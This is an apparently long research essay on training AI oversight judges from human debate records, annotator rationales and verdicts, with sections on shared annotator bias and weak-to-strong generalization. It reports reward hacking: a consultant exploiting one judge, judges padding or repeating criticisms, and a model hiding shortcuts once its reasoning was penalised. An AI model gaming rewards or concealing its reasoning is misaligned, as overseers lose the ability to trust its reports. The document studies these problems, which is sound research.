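Half of the debaters' speeches in the New York records defend a wrong answer. A model that imitates them is told which side to defend and learns what someone on that side would write, which it can do equally well whether the side is right or wrong. Writing a good speech may still require some of the skills of judging, such as finding relevant evidence and anticipating what an opponent will say.

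In experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, a debater model trained only to imitate speeches could write passable ones but was not yet a good judge of the same questions. When allowed to choose which answer to defend, with the full story in front of it, it chose the right one 66 per cent of the time. The trained judge, which never saw the story, averaged 77 per cent from reading debates. The judge was a much larger model, and the researchers don't give the debater's score before it imitated any speeches, so the imitation could have helped or hurt.

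A model rewarded for persuasion learns different things depending on whether it faces an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater to persuade a judge against an opponent, and a consultant to persuade the same judge without one. As the debater improved, it quoted 96 per cent more words from the story under debate. The consultant won the judge over in about half of its sessions, up from 36 per cent, but the judge became no more accurate. Almost everything the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. It had apparently learned the weaknesses of one judge, since its new tactics transferred poorly to a different judge, GPT-4o, whereas the debater's gains transferred almost perfectly.

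An opponent doesn't remove that danger. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 with differing results. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate exploited their reward less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but that debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

An oversight model seems likely to learn more from the judge's side of a transcript than from the debaters' side. An experimenter could test this by training three copies of one model, the first on the debaters' speeches, the second on the judges' comments and changing probabilities, and the third on final verdicts alone. All three would then judge debates about new stories and about an unrelated subject. The 154 human debates from New York would give the second copy very little training data, so the experimenter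 would first have to record many more people judging.

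## What models learned from annotators' written reasons

Records of people judging debates are scarce, but annotators have written reasons for hundreds of thousands of ordinary verdicts. Researchers were training on annotators' reasons well before today's language models. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to label film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the phrases that justified each label. They then removed those phrases from copies of the reviews, and trained a classifier to be less certain about the copies than about the originals. This classifier labelled new reviews significantly more accurately than one trained on the labels alone.

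Written explanations have produced more mixed results. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers explain about 570,000 labels in natural language inference. A model trained to write explanations as well as labels got about 84 per cent of the labels right, the same as a model trained only on the labels. In *Explain Yourself!*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model on human explanations and had it write new ones for a second model to use in a commonsense quiz. They reported a 10 per cent improvement on the best earlier system. A highlight only marks evidence in the text, whereas an explanation also contains the writer's phrasing, which a model can learn to imitate without judging any better.

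OpenAI used critiques written by people to train critic models. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to imitate people's criticisms of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and the models' criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The researchers also found signs that the models could recognise flaws they didn't mention. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert bugs into code for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* and to describe each bug as if they had just discovered it, so each description matched a real bug. They then trained a critic with reinforcement learning on people's rankings of critiques. Reviewers preferred its comments to those of paid programmers for 63 per cent of naturally occurring bugs, although it also reported bugs that didn't exist.

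In both projects, a person reads the criticism and decides what to do. An oversight model that works alone has to reach the verdict itself, and it isn't obvious that learning to write reasons improves its verdicts.

### The HelpSteer reasons

HelpSteer2 provides an early test of this. Its annotators worked through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and followed a fixed order of priorities, with obeying the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They got almost no guidance on how to write their reasons, which average about four sentences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues dropped the 7.6 per cent that didn't indicate which answer was better. Where they needed only one annotator's reasons for a comparison, they chose at random among the annotators whose verdict matched the final one, which at least excluded reasons that favoured the losing answer.

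When a language model sorted the rationales by topic, 61 per cent mentioned correctness, but only 6 per cent mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour. The researchers credit their guidelines for this gap. The gap could equally mean that style influenced the annotators without their mentioning it, as the position of the stockings influenced the shoppers choosing among them.

The comparison that favoured verdicts over full justifications, 90.0 to 88.1 on RewardBench, looks different when split by type of question:

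| What the model produces | Overall | Hard chat questions | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's own comparison | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| Full justification, then verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| A sentence stating the preference | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Only which answer is better | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| A score for each answer | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |

Training on full justifications worked slightly better than training on bare verdicts for hard chat questions, which most resemble the material people had annotated. It worked less well for mathematics and code, where the model did slightly worse than before training. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to comment on answers as a chat annotator does instead of solving the problem. These differences are rough, because the researchers saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one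 that scored highest on RewardBench itself. When the model was trained on one justification per comparison instead of up to three, its overall score dropped to 86.1, so a variety of reasons seems to help a model that imitates them.

HelpSteer3 had better-qualified annotators, more than 6,400 of them from 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the internet but not use language models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained a generative reward model on the annotators' verdicts, and it scored 75.1 on JudgeBench, compared with 73.7 for the best model that only gives scores. We can't learn much about human reasons from this gap, because the generative model learned by reinforcement learning to write its own reasons. It also started from a different language model, because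 the one used for the scoring models didn't work.

The same team also collected longer feedback for *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 7,000 people wrote 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of individual answers, and others rewrote some of the answers to fix the faults. The team trained one model to imitate the feedback and another to imitate the rewriting. When trained only to imitate, the rewriting model often just copied the original answer, presumably because people had left most of the words alone and copying therefore kept the loss low. The team corrected this with examples of good and bad edits. The finished system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 92.3. It reached that score by generating many drafts, comments and edits, so the result doesn't isolate what the human feedback contributed.

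### From a rationale to a list of faults

Wang, Liu and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, used the HelpSteer3 reasons to train a judge model. They rewarded it for finding the same faults as the annotators, not for imitating their wording.

GPT-5 first turned the comments into checklists. For each comparison, it read the conversation, both answers and all three annotators' comments, then listed the separate reasons. The researchers told it to keep only faults, merge duplicates, and drop anything vague or contradictory, though it could add details from the answers to make a vague complaint specific. They inspected 93 checklists by hand and considered them faithful. They built a test set of 1,000 comparisons with three to seven reasons each.

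In one comparison, the user had asked for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit 100". Answer A gave four slogans ending in hashtags. Answer B gave three labelled options under a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters. People preferred B, and their checklist has four reasons:

1. A never mentions the product name, Tips.
2. A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
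3. A goes over 100 characters.
4. B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The last reason counts against the winner, and a good judge should notice it too. Two OpenAI models picked B. The weaker one, o3-mini, cited three things in B's favor: its emojis, its labels and the mention of the limit in its heading. It did not check any lengths, and it matched none of the four reasons. The stronger one, o3, cited the missing name, the excess length and the missing idea, and matched three of the four.

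The language model that matches a judge's reasons to the checklist gives each pairing a score between 0, for no match or a vague one, and 1, for a full match. Each reason can belong to only one pair, since otherwise a catch-all complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" might count as the missing name, the hashtags and the length all at once. If $S_k$ is the highest total score that any set of pairs can reach on comparison $k$, and $|H_k|$ is the number of human reasons, the rationale consistency over $N$ comparisons is

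$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

For the advertisements, o3 scores 3/4 and o3-mini scores 0. In testing, every model had to give the same number of reasons, such as its top five. Among 19 recent models, the best reached about 0.4. The two OpenAI models chose the preferred answer about equally often across the whole test, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. The researchers call this gap "deceptive alignment", but that term usually means a model faking good behaviour to get through training, and nothing in their results suggests that o3-mini did this.

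In training, the reward for reasons is the average precision described earlier, which also depends on the order in which they are listed. If o3's three matching reasons came first, the precision at each match would be 1, and the score would be (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4, or 0.75. If remarks about emojis and layout came before them, the score would be (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) ÷ 4, or 0.36. o3-mini's reasons would score 0, even though its verdict was correct.

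The formula doesn't penalize weak reasons at the end of the list, because it counts precision only at the positions where a match occurs. A judge that already has 0.75 could add ten more guesses, and if the last one mentioned hashtags, its score would rise to 0.83. The researchers didn't limit the length of the list in training, but they did in testing, so padding can't explain the consistency scores they report.

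### What the combined reward changed

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained judges of two sizes on HelpSteer3, each with and without the reward for reasons, and kept everything else the same.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| 14 billion parameters | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| 30 billion parameters | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
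| 30 billion parameters | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The JudgeBench percentages are consistent with a rise from 245 to 277 correct verdicts out of 350 for the smaller judge, and from 265 to 287 for the larger. That is a large improvement for a change in the reward alone. JudgeBench scores verdicts against objectively correct answers rather than annotators' preferences, so the judges had learned more than the HelpSteer3 annotators' tastes. This is the best evidence so far that human reasons can improve an oversight model's verdicts. The evidence from HelpSteer2, where the model had to imitate the reasons word by word, points the opposite way.

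On comparisons from HelpSteer3, the larger judge's rationale consistency was 25.1 per cent before training. Training with the verdict-only reward lowered it to 21.1 per cent, while training with the combined reward raised it to 37.2 per cent. Both versions earned about the same reward for verdicts during training, so a developer who tracked only verdicts would not have seen the reasons getting worse. The verdict-only judge had stopped checking details and started making remarks such as "Response B is more detailed".

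The researchers also used each of the two larger judges to train an assistant. On creative writing, the assistant trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1 and the other scored 62.0. The researchers suggest that creative requests often contain small requirements, such as a word limit, that a careless judge overlooks. On difficult prompts, the assistants scored 21.2 and 19.1, a difference within the margin of error.

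Models rewarded only for their reasons gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. A model can therefore learn to write reasons that people would give without using them to decide, which also matters for interpreting these successes.

### How much a match is worth

The gain in consistency mostly disappeared on unfamiliar material. For creative writing, different annotators compared 207 pairs of texts. The larger judge's consistency rose only from 23.9 to 25.3 per cent after training with the combined reward, while verdict-only training lowered it to 16.8 per cent. On this new kind of task, the human reasons mainly prevented that drop. They don't seem to have taught the judge much about what people look for in a story or a film review.

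Some of the improvement in the reasons also follows automatically from the checklists. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8 to 62.0 per cent under verdict-only training, and fell to 0.05 per cent under the combined reward. GPT-5 had removed everything except faults from the checklists, so praise could hardly ever match them. A judge trained with the combined reward would stop praising even if it had learned nothing about which faults matter.

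The matching is another weak point. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared two AI models as matchers and found that they gave almost identical consistency scores, but two models can make the same mistakes. One printed example shows how a matcher can go wrong. Two answers describe the moves of a fighting-game character, and the worse one misspells the character's name and lacks a section on her unique abilities. The untrained judge's comment that the better answer included that section counted as a match, but the verdict-only judge's comment that the better answer had all the required sections did not. The verdict-only judge's correct comment about the misspelled name didn't count either, because the annotators hadn't listed that error, so its consistency for this comparison was zero.

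A human reason can also be wrong, or at least debatable. By my count, three of Answer A's four slogans exceed 100 characters with hashtags included, and none do without them. The user never said whether the limit was in characters or words, and the researchers call it a word count at one point. If the user meant words, both answers comply, and a judge that said so would be correct but wouldn't get the point.

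The checklist sometimes leaves out the best remark. In another comparison, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One annotator noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas. The user had probably confused two of Thatcher's ministers, Douglas Hurd and Geoffrey Howe. GPT-5 discarded the annotator's note as extraneous when it made the checklist. When the researchers later tested GPT-5 as a judge, it brought up Douglas Hurd as its second reason and got no credit for it. Its consistency was still perfect because it matched all three reasons on the checklist, but in training the unmatched remark would have cut its score for reasons from 1 to 0.81.

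Even a perfect matcher would measure only agreement with these annotators. Whether 0.4 is low depends on how many of the same reasons a new group of people would give. If they also recovered about 40 per cent, the best models would agree with the annotators about as much as other people do.

### Two similar methods

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a more lenient method that another Alibaba team developed at about the same time. The judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, whatever its reasons, plus a bonus if its main criticisms overlap enough with the human ones. It receives nothing for a wrong verdict.

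The team first tested whether a language model can recognise bad reasons without human help. They labelled 49 of a judge's critiques as sound or unsound. GPT-5 mini matched these labels 49 per cent of the time when asked directly, which is about chance, and 86 per cent of the time when it compared the critiques with the annotators' comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73 to 92 per cent. The sample is tiny, and newer models may need less help, but this is direct evidence that the human comments contained something the models couldn't produce themselves.

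Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training comparisons had human critiques, so a second model learned to predict the bonus from those, estimated it for the rest, and kept learning as the judge changed. Removing the bonus lowered the judge's score on all seven tests. The paper reports that the average fell from 64.8 to 61.6, but the seven scores it lists for the full method average 63.4, so the real difference is about 1.9 points, not 3.2. The gain is modest, but more believable because it appears on every test.

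*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also rewards a judge only when both its verdict and its reasons are right, but people wrote few of the reference reasons. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged three annotators' comments into a single review. The other datasets had only verdicts, so Gemini had to explain each verdict it was given. Its instructions said that deciding the winner was not its task, so it would have written a reason even for a wrong verdict. This is close to the experiments in which people defended a choice they hadn't made.

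The results still resemble the Qwen team's. Lai and colleagues measure what they call spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts whose reasons don't fit the reference. For a judge with 14 billion parameters, it was 40.0 per cent on HelpSteer3 before training, 46.9 per cent after training on verdicts alone, and 29.2 per cent after R-Align. The two trained judges were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (75.5 and 76.3 per cent), but on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the verdict-only judge scored 88.1 per cent and the R-Align judge 92.0. An assistant trained with the verdict-only judge averaged 59.4 over eight tests, compared with 61.7 when trained with the R-Align judge.

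Lai and colleagues also show that accuracy can be misleading. Two existing judges had similar accuracy on HelpSteer3, at 74.1 and 74.7 per cent, but the second had far more spurious correctness. An assistant trained with the first judge kept improving, while one trained with the second received higher and higher rewards as its actual performance collapsed. Across the judges they tested, the share of verdicts with both the right answer and fitting reasons correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the resulting assistant, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. They tested only a handful of judges, several of them variants of the same model, so the exact correlations don't mean much.

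Gemini 3 Pro also decided which reasons fitted its references, and it had the lowest spurious correctness of any model in the study. People who checked 53 of its decisions mostly agreed with them. Lai and colleagues admit that different reasons can justify the same verdict, but argue that this rarely matters because the strongest models nearly always fit the references. However, those models may fit them because they reason like Gemini.

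### The missing comparison

All these studies compare training with and without reasons. Imitating the reasons made verdicts slightly worse, while rewarding judges for matching them made verdicts better. Nobody seems to have trained the same judge on the same comparisons twice, once with human reasons and once with machine-written ones. R-Align suggests that mostly machine-written reasons can work. The Qwen team says people will remain necessary for the foreseeable future because even the best models match only about 40 per cent of human reasons. That doesn't follow, because a model could find different faults that are just as real, and a judge might learn equally well from those.

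GPT-5's role in the Qwen study makes this harder to settle. It read both answers while turning the comments into checklists, and it could add details that no annotator had written. A judge with 14 billion parameters may therefore have learned partly from GPT-5. To test this, a researcher could have GPT-5 write a second set of checklists without seeing the human comments.

The usual control in experiments like this is to shuffle the reasons, so that each comparison gets reasons written for another. This would work if the models were trained to imitate the reasons. If a model trained on shuffled reasons did as well as one trained on the real ones, the models could only have learned the reasons' general form. The control would show very little if the models were instead rewarded for matching the reasons, because a judge looking at advertisements would almost never match a complaint about Margaret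 Thatcher. Nearly every attempt would earn zero, and the judge would have almost nothing to learn from.

A fairer control would reward the judge for pointing out any specific fault that is actually in the answer, whether or not an annotator mentioned it. If that worked as well as the human checklists, the benefit would have come from making the judge look closely, and the annotators' sense of which faults matter would have added nothing. The JudgeBench results fit that explanation quite well, because a judge that looks closely can find a wrong answer without knowing what people care about. The small gain on creative writing fits it too. Even then, better reasons may not lead to better verdicts, as Shao and colleagues found with their proof checker.

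### Whether the reasons become a performance

A judge rewarded for its reasons may learn to write whatever earns the reward while still deciding by other means. On 13 October 2026 Google described a similar case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so the drop in discussion didn't show that it was taking fewer. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

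Judges have also learned to exploit their rewards. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the team first rewarded the judge for the share of human criticisms it recovered. The judge then produced too many criticisms and did worse on the tests. The team switched to a measure that also penalises unmatched criticisms. Late in training, the judge began repeating one criticism. Its reward for reasons rose while its reward for verdicts fell, and the team had to tell the matching model to look for repetition.

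In Google's case, a monitor reads a model's reasoning to learn what the model is doing, so the reasoning becomes useless if it leaves out the shortcut. A judge's reasons are instead claims about somebody else's answer, and anyone can check them against that answer. If a judge says that a slogan is too long, a person can count the characters, even if the judge preferred the other slogan for a different reason. Both Alibaba methods also score only the reasons that the judge presents with its verdict, not any working it does beforehand. A developer could therefore reward the presented reasons and, like Google, avoid penalising the working, although training on one may still affect the other.

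Checking whether a judge's stated reasons are true can't reveal a reason the judge left out. A judge could prefer Answer B for its neat labels but list three real faults in Answer A as its reasons. Those reasons would pass the check, and the judge would still choose neat labels over a better answer elsewhere. A researcher could detect this by fixing the listed faults, much as one might correct the total in the coat example to test an annotator. Adding the name Tips to Answer A and deleting its hashtags removes all three faults, while Answer B still leaves out the idea of playing in advance. A judge that had relied on its stated reasons should now choose A, so one that still chose B would have been relying on something else.

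When other people will use a critic's comments, the quality of those comments matters more than what caused the verdict. The RM-NLHF team, which developed the more forgiving method, tested the quality of critiques by giving them to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asking it to improve the answers using only those critiques. With critiques from the judge trained on human reasons, the improved answers solved 87.2 per cent of a set of programming problems, compared with 82.3 per cent with critiques from a judge trained on verdicts alone. The difference was smaller on mathematics, at 68.4 against 67.0 per cent.

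## Whether a trained overseer can judge better than its teachers

An overseer trained on people's verdicts and reasons would have limited use if it could never judge better than those people. Psychologists began studying a similar question in the 1960s by building simple models of expert judges, and they found that the models often beat the experts.

### Copies of clinicians

In 1963 the psychologist Benjamin Kleinmuntz turned a record of deliberation into a computer program. He had an expert think aloud about college students' results on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and turned the remarks into rules for identifying poorly adjusted students. The program could then apply the same rules to every student, unaffected by fatigue.

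Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, modeled experts from their verdicts alone. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on the patients' MMPI scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of a patient's 11 scores, to reproduce the ratings as closely as possible. He didn't use the patients' diagnoses to choose the weights, yet 25 of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist they copied.

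The table gives correlations with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match:

| | Psychologists | Formulas copying them |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average of all 29 ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The typical improvement is small. A formula copying the typical psychologist closed only about a sixth of the gap between that psychologist's accuracy and the 0.46 reached by a formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves. But the improvement mostly persisted on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients, they were more accurate than the psychologists they copied in 72 per cent of comparisons on the remaining nine-tenths.

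### Why a copy can beat the original

People sometimes judge the same case differently because they get bored, tired, ill or distracted, but a formula gives it the same verdict every time. An annotator might usually check the arithmetic in answers about discounts but skip it late in the day. A model fitted to several hundred of that annotator's verdicts could learn that arithmetic matters and then check it consistently.

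Psychologists describe this with the lens model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy $r_a$ into parts:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

A cue is anything the judge can go by, such as a test score or the length of an answer.

- $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth.
- $R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's verdicts, and psychologists usually read it as consistency.
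- $G$ is the correlation between those two weighted sums, so it is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave out. It is positive if the judge knows something true that a weighted sum of these cues misses.

A formula that copies the judge is perfectly consistent but leaves out this extra knowledge, so its accuracy is $G R_e$. With $G$ = 0.9, $R_e$ = 0.8, $R_s$ = 0.7 and $C$ = 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.50 and the formula's is 0.72. If $C$ is 0.5 instead, the second term of the equation adds 0.21 and the judge's accuracy also reaches 0.72, because the extra knowledge makes up for the judge's inconsistency.

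A low $R_s$ doesn't prove that a judge is careless, since someone who faithfully applies a complicated rule will also depart from a weighted sum. Goldberg's data may include such a case. On one group of 181 patients, the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the typical formula 0.13. That group also had the highest $C$ of the seven, at 0.19.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and the formulas' averaged 0.64. $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$ were all close to 0.8 on average, while $C$ was only 0.05. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.)

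The figure from the formulas is an estimate, calculated as $G R_e$ rather than measured on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also points out that earlier reviews didn't properly correct for measurement error, which may have biased their results.

Copying helped less when the judges were experts or had to find the cues themselves. $C$ averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Annotators reading two long answers also have to find the cues, so a crude formula would probably miss more of what they know than Goldberg's formulas missed of what his judges knew.

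A language model can learn much more than a weighted sum, including some of the knowledge that $C$ measures. But that ability also lets it learn complicated bad habits or memorise individual verdicts, as AlphaGo's network memorised the results of human games. It can improve on an inconsistent annotator only if it has enough records to average over and the annotator's mistakes follow no pattern it could learn.

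The model also improves less on its teachers' verdicts if developers have already averaged them. In Goldberg's study, the average of all 29 ratings was more accurate than the typical formula, and a formula trained to copy that average was no more accurate than the average itself. Datasets such as HelpSteer3 combine several verdicts on each item, which already removes some of the inconsistency that training a model would otherwise remove.

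### Errors that annotators share

Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose $n$ annotators score an answer, and each score is the answer's true quality, plus an error $b$ that they all share, plus a random personal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $b$ = 0.1 and $\sigma$ = 0.4, the expected error is 0.17 for one annotator and 0.02 for sixteen. Adding more annotators never brings it below 0.01. A model that learns to predict their average score also learns $b$. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model of judges with "common misconceptions" would weight the information as badly as the judges do.

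The term $b$ distorts comparisons only when it favours one kind of answer. Suppose a short answer is truly better than a tidy one by 0.05, but everyone overrates tidy answers by 0.1. Adding annotators then makes the wrong verdict more likely. If the personal errors follow a normal distribution with the same $\sigma$ of 0.4, the short answer has a 46 per cent chance of scoring higher with one annotator, 36 per cent with the average of 16, and only 4 per cent with the average of 400.

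This reverses the usual argument for large groups, the Condorcet jury theorem. Under the theorem, a majority is more likely to be right than one voter if, among other conditions, voters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors and systematic biases can weaken or reverse the majority's advantage.

Panels of AI judges clearly have this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models provided about as much information as two independent votes, and that the best single model beat the panel. By the standard formula $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones when the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is about 0.44.

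People have shared biases too. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list several that psychologists have studied for decades. For example, adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer, and seeing a number can pull their estimates towards it. The researchers argue that these biases also distort the feedback developers use to train AI systems.

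### Strong models with weaker teachers

Some researchers hope that a capable model will judge correctly even where its teachers were wrong. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by using a weak model in place of the human teachers. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. According to the summary in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them.

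The measure of success was

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the same strong model's score when it is trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap. Results were much worse on the task closest to oversight, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. There the students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap, which would be a score of 63 in this example.

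A trained model can judge better than its teachers when it can already apply a rule that fits their labels better than any rule that reproduces their mistakes. For example, if teachers choose between two answers to each of 100 discount questions and make ten random mistakes, "choose the right total" fits their verdicts as well as any simple rule, and a model that can do the sums may learn it. But if all ten mistakes favour a tidy answer with a wrong total, and the teachers always choose a tidy answer over an untidy one, "choose the tidy answer, or the right total if neither is tidy" could fit all 100 verdicts. Training would then reward the model for learning the teachers' bias.

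Human teachers may be harder to surpass than the weak models that Burns and colleagues used. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may be very good at predicting human mistakes, and imitation training rewards it for predicting them.

Recent theory also suggests that a shared bias limits how much a student can improve. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a student can beat its teacher if pretraining gives it a good enough start. The student improves at first, then levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's bias.

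Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, examined which teachers a student should learn from. They proved that simple linear students pick up only the errors they can represent and filter out the rest. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but a student ends up with an error of 3 after learning from one set and 6 after learning from the other. The most accurate annotators therefore aren't always the best teachers. The proof doesn't cover large language models, which can represent almost any habit that annotators have and so may filter out much less.

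Li and Cai also explain why verdicts alone can't reveal an error that all annotators share. If every annotator overrates tidy answers by 0.1, their scores are exactly the same as if tidy answers really were 0.1 better and the annotators had no bias. Disagreements between annotators don't help, because they show only how one person's errors differ from another's. In an example with two teachers, even unlimited unlabelled data is consistent with two possible worlds, and a different teacher deserves more trust in each.

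A developer needs some correct labels to break the tie, but may not need many. For the students that Li and Cai studied, the number needed depends on how many teachers the developer is choosing among, not on how complex the student is.

### Building a system that tolerates shared errors

If developers can't find the shared errors, they might design an oversight system that doesn't depend on any one human judgement. Hilton and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), discuss a way to do this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). They assume that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

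In their version of debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Before they start, Bob chooses a rule for rejecting human answers, which may reject answers to at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate relies on a rejected answer, Bob may replace it with anything he likes. In theory, Alice then wins only if her argument would still hold if any fraction ε of the human answers were wrong. An argument that depends on one person's impression of a contract would probably fail, but one with several separate lines of evidence could succeed, unless a single rule could remove them all.

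In practice, a frozen copy of Bob would serve as the rule, and the system would test it on sample questions to check that it didn't reject too many. Bob would need to have worked out most of his objections before the debate begins, which Hilton and Irving recognise could be very hard.

The value of ε also depends on which questions it covers. People may be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that fall mostly within that 1 per cent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI systems that do safety research, because training pressure leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

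Another problem, raised by a commenter on the post, is that the human answers relevant to one question may be a tiny fraction of the total. Bob could then reject all of them, and Alice could win only if she could prove her claim without relying on human answers. A second comment was about how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The suggestions in reply were to pay for more careful judgement from larger teams of experts, or to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. The second method finds roughly the largest ε at which the system still makes useful progress, which may be far from the real error rate.

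A developer could also try to reduce the shared error $b$ by choosing a more varied jury of annotators. If half of them overrate tidy answers by 0.1 and the other half underrate them by 0.1, the errors cancel and $b$ is zero. If the second half instead overrate them by only 0.05, $b$ falls to 0.075 and the lowest possible squared error falls from 0.01 to about 0.006.

It is hard to know which differences between people matter. Jurors of different ages and nationalities may still share a preference for headings and bullet points. According to a well-known theorem, diverse groups generally beat more competent ones, but Karge (2025) notes in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* that critics have questioned its mathematics. Variety is also hard to get from machines. *Wisdom from Diversity* reports that simply averaging the answers of several language models can worsen their biases because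 the models are too alike, whereas locally weighted averages reduced bias and improved accuracy.

A jury also can't supply knowledge that none of its members has. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited expertise and biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. In AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science* treats it as an open question whether pooling several people's ratings, or letting them talk before they rate, would improve training. The panels in the debate experiments gained almost nothing from talking afterwards.

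### Keeping the records that proved right

Developers sometimes find out later who was right, such as when a forecast comes true, a patient recovers, or a program crashes. They could then train only on the records whose verdicts proved correct.

*Trust Functions* (2026) has some of the best recent results for a related method. The method trains a second model to predict, from a weak teacher's internal activity, whether each of the teacher's labels is correct, and keeps only the labels that are probably correct. On multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, students trained on these labels did about as well as students trained on correct answers. Each student could then teach the next, with further gains.

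Developers cannot read human annotators' internal activity. The annotators' stated confidence is probably the nearest substitute. It was informative in the debate experiments, but confident people can share a mistake too. The second model must also learn what a correct label looks like, and all three subjects have answers that someone can check.

Deleting wrong verdicts can strengthen a bias, even when the developer knows exactly which verdicts are wrong. The annotator who preferred the short answer in all 100 pairs about discounts was wrong in 50 of them. Deleting those 50 verdicts left only pairs that the short answer won. If the developer corrects them instead, all 100 pairs remain and the short answer wins half, as it should. A developer who knows the right answer should therefore usually correct a bare verdict rather than delete it.

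Filtering records by outcome also rewards luck. If a building project has a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time, "on time" is the sensible prediction, but the filter would delete it 30 per cent of the time and keep the worse prediction that the project would finish late. Where annotators give probabilities, scoring them over many cases is fairer than sorting individual verdicts into right and wrong.

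When developers can't later check which judgments were correct, they often rely on agreement instead. *DC-W2S* (2026), for instance, uses consensus to select reliable parts of noisy data for training a model that checks reasoning steps in biology. Filtering by agreement can remove isolated mistakes, but it keeps shared ones. In the earlier example, 400 annotators would almost always have settled on the wrong answer, and a consensus filter could have rated that answer among the most reliable in the dataset.

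### Giving proven judges more weight

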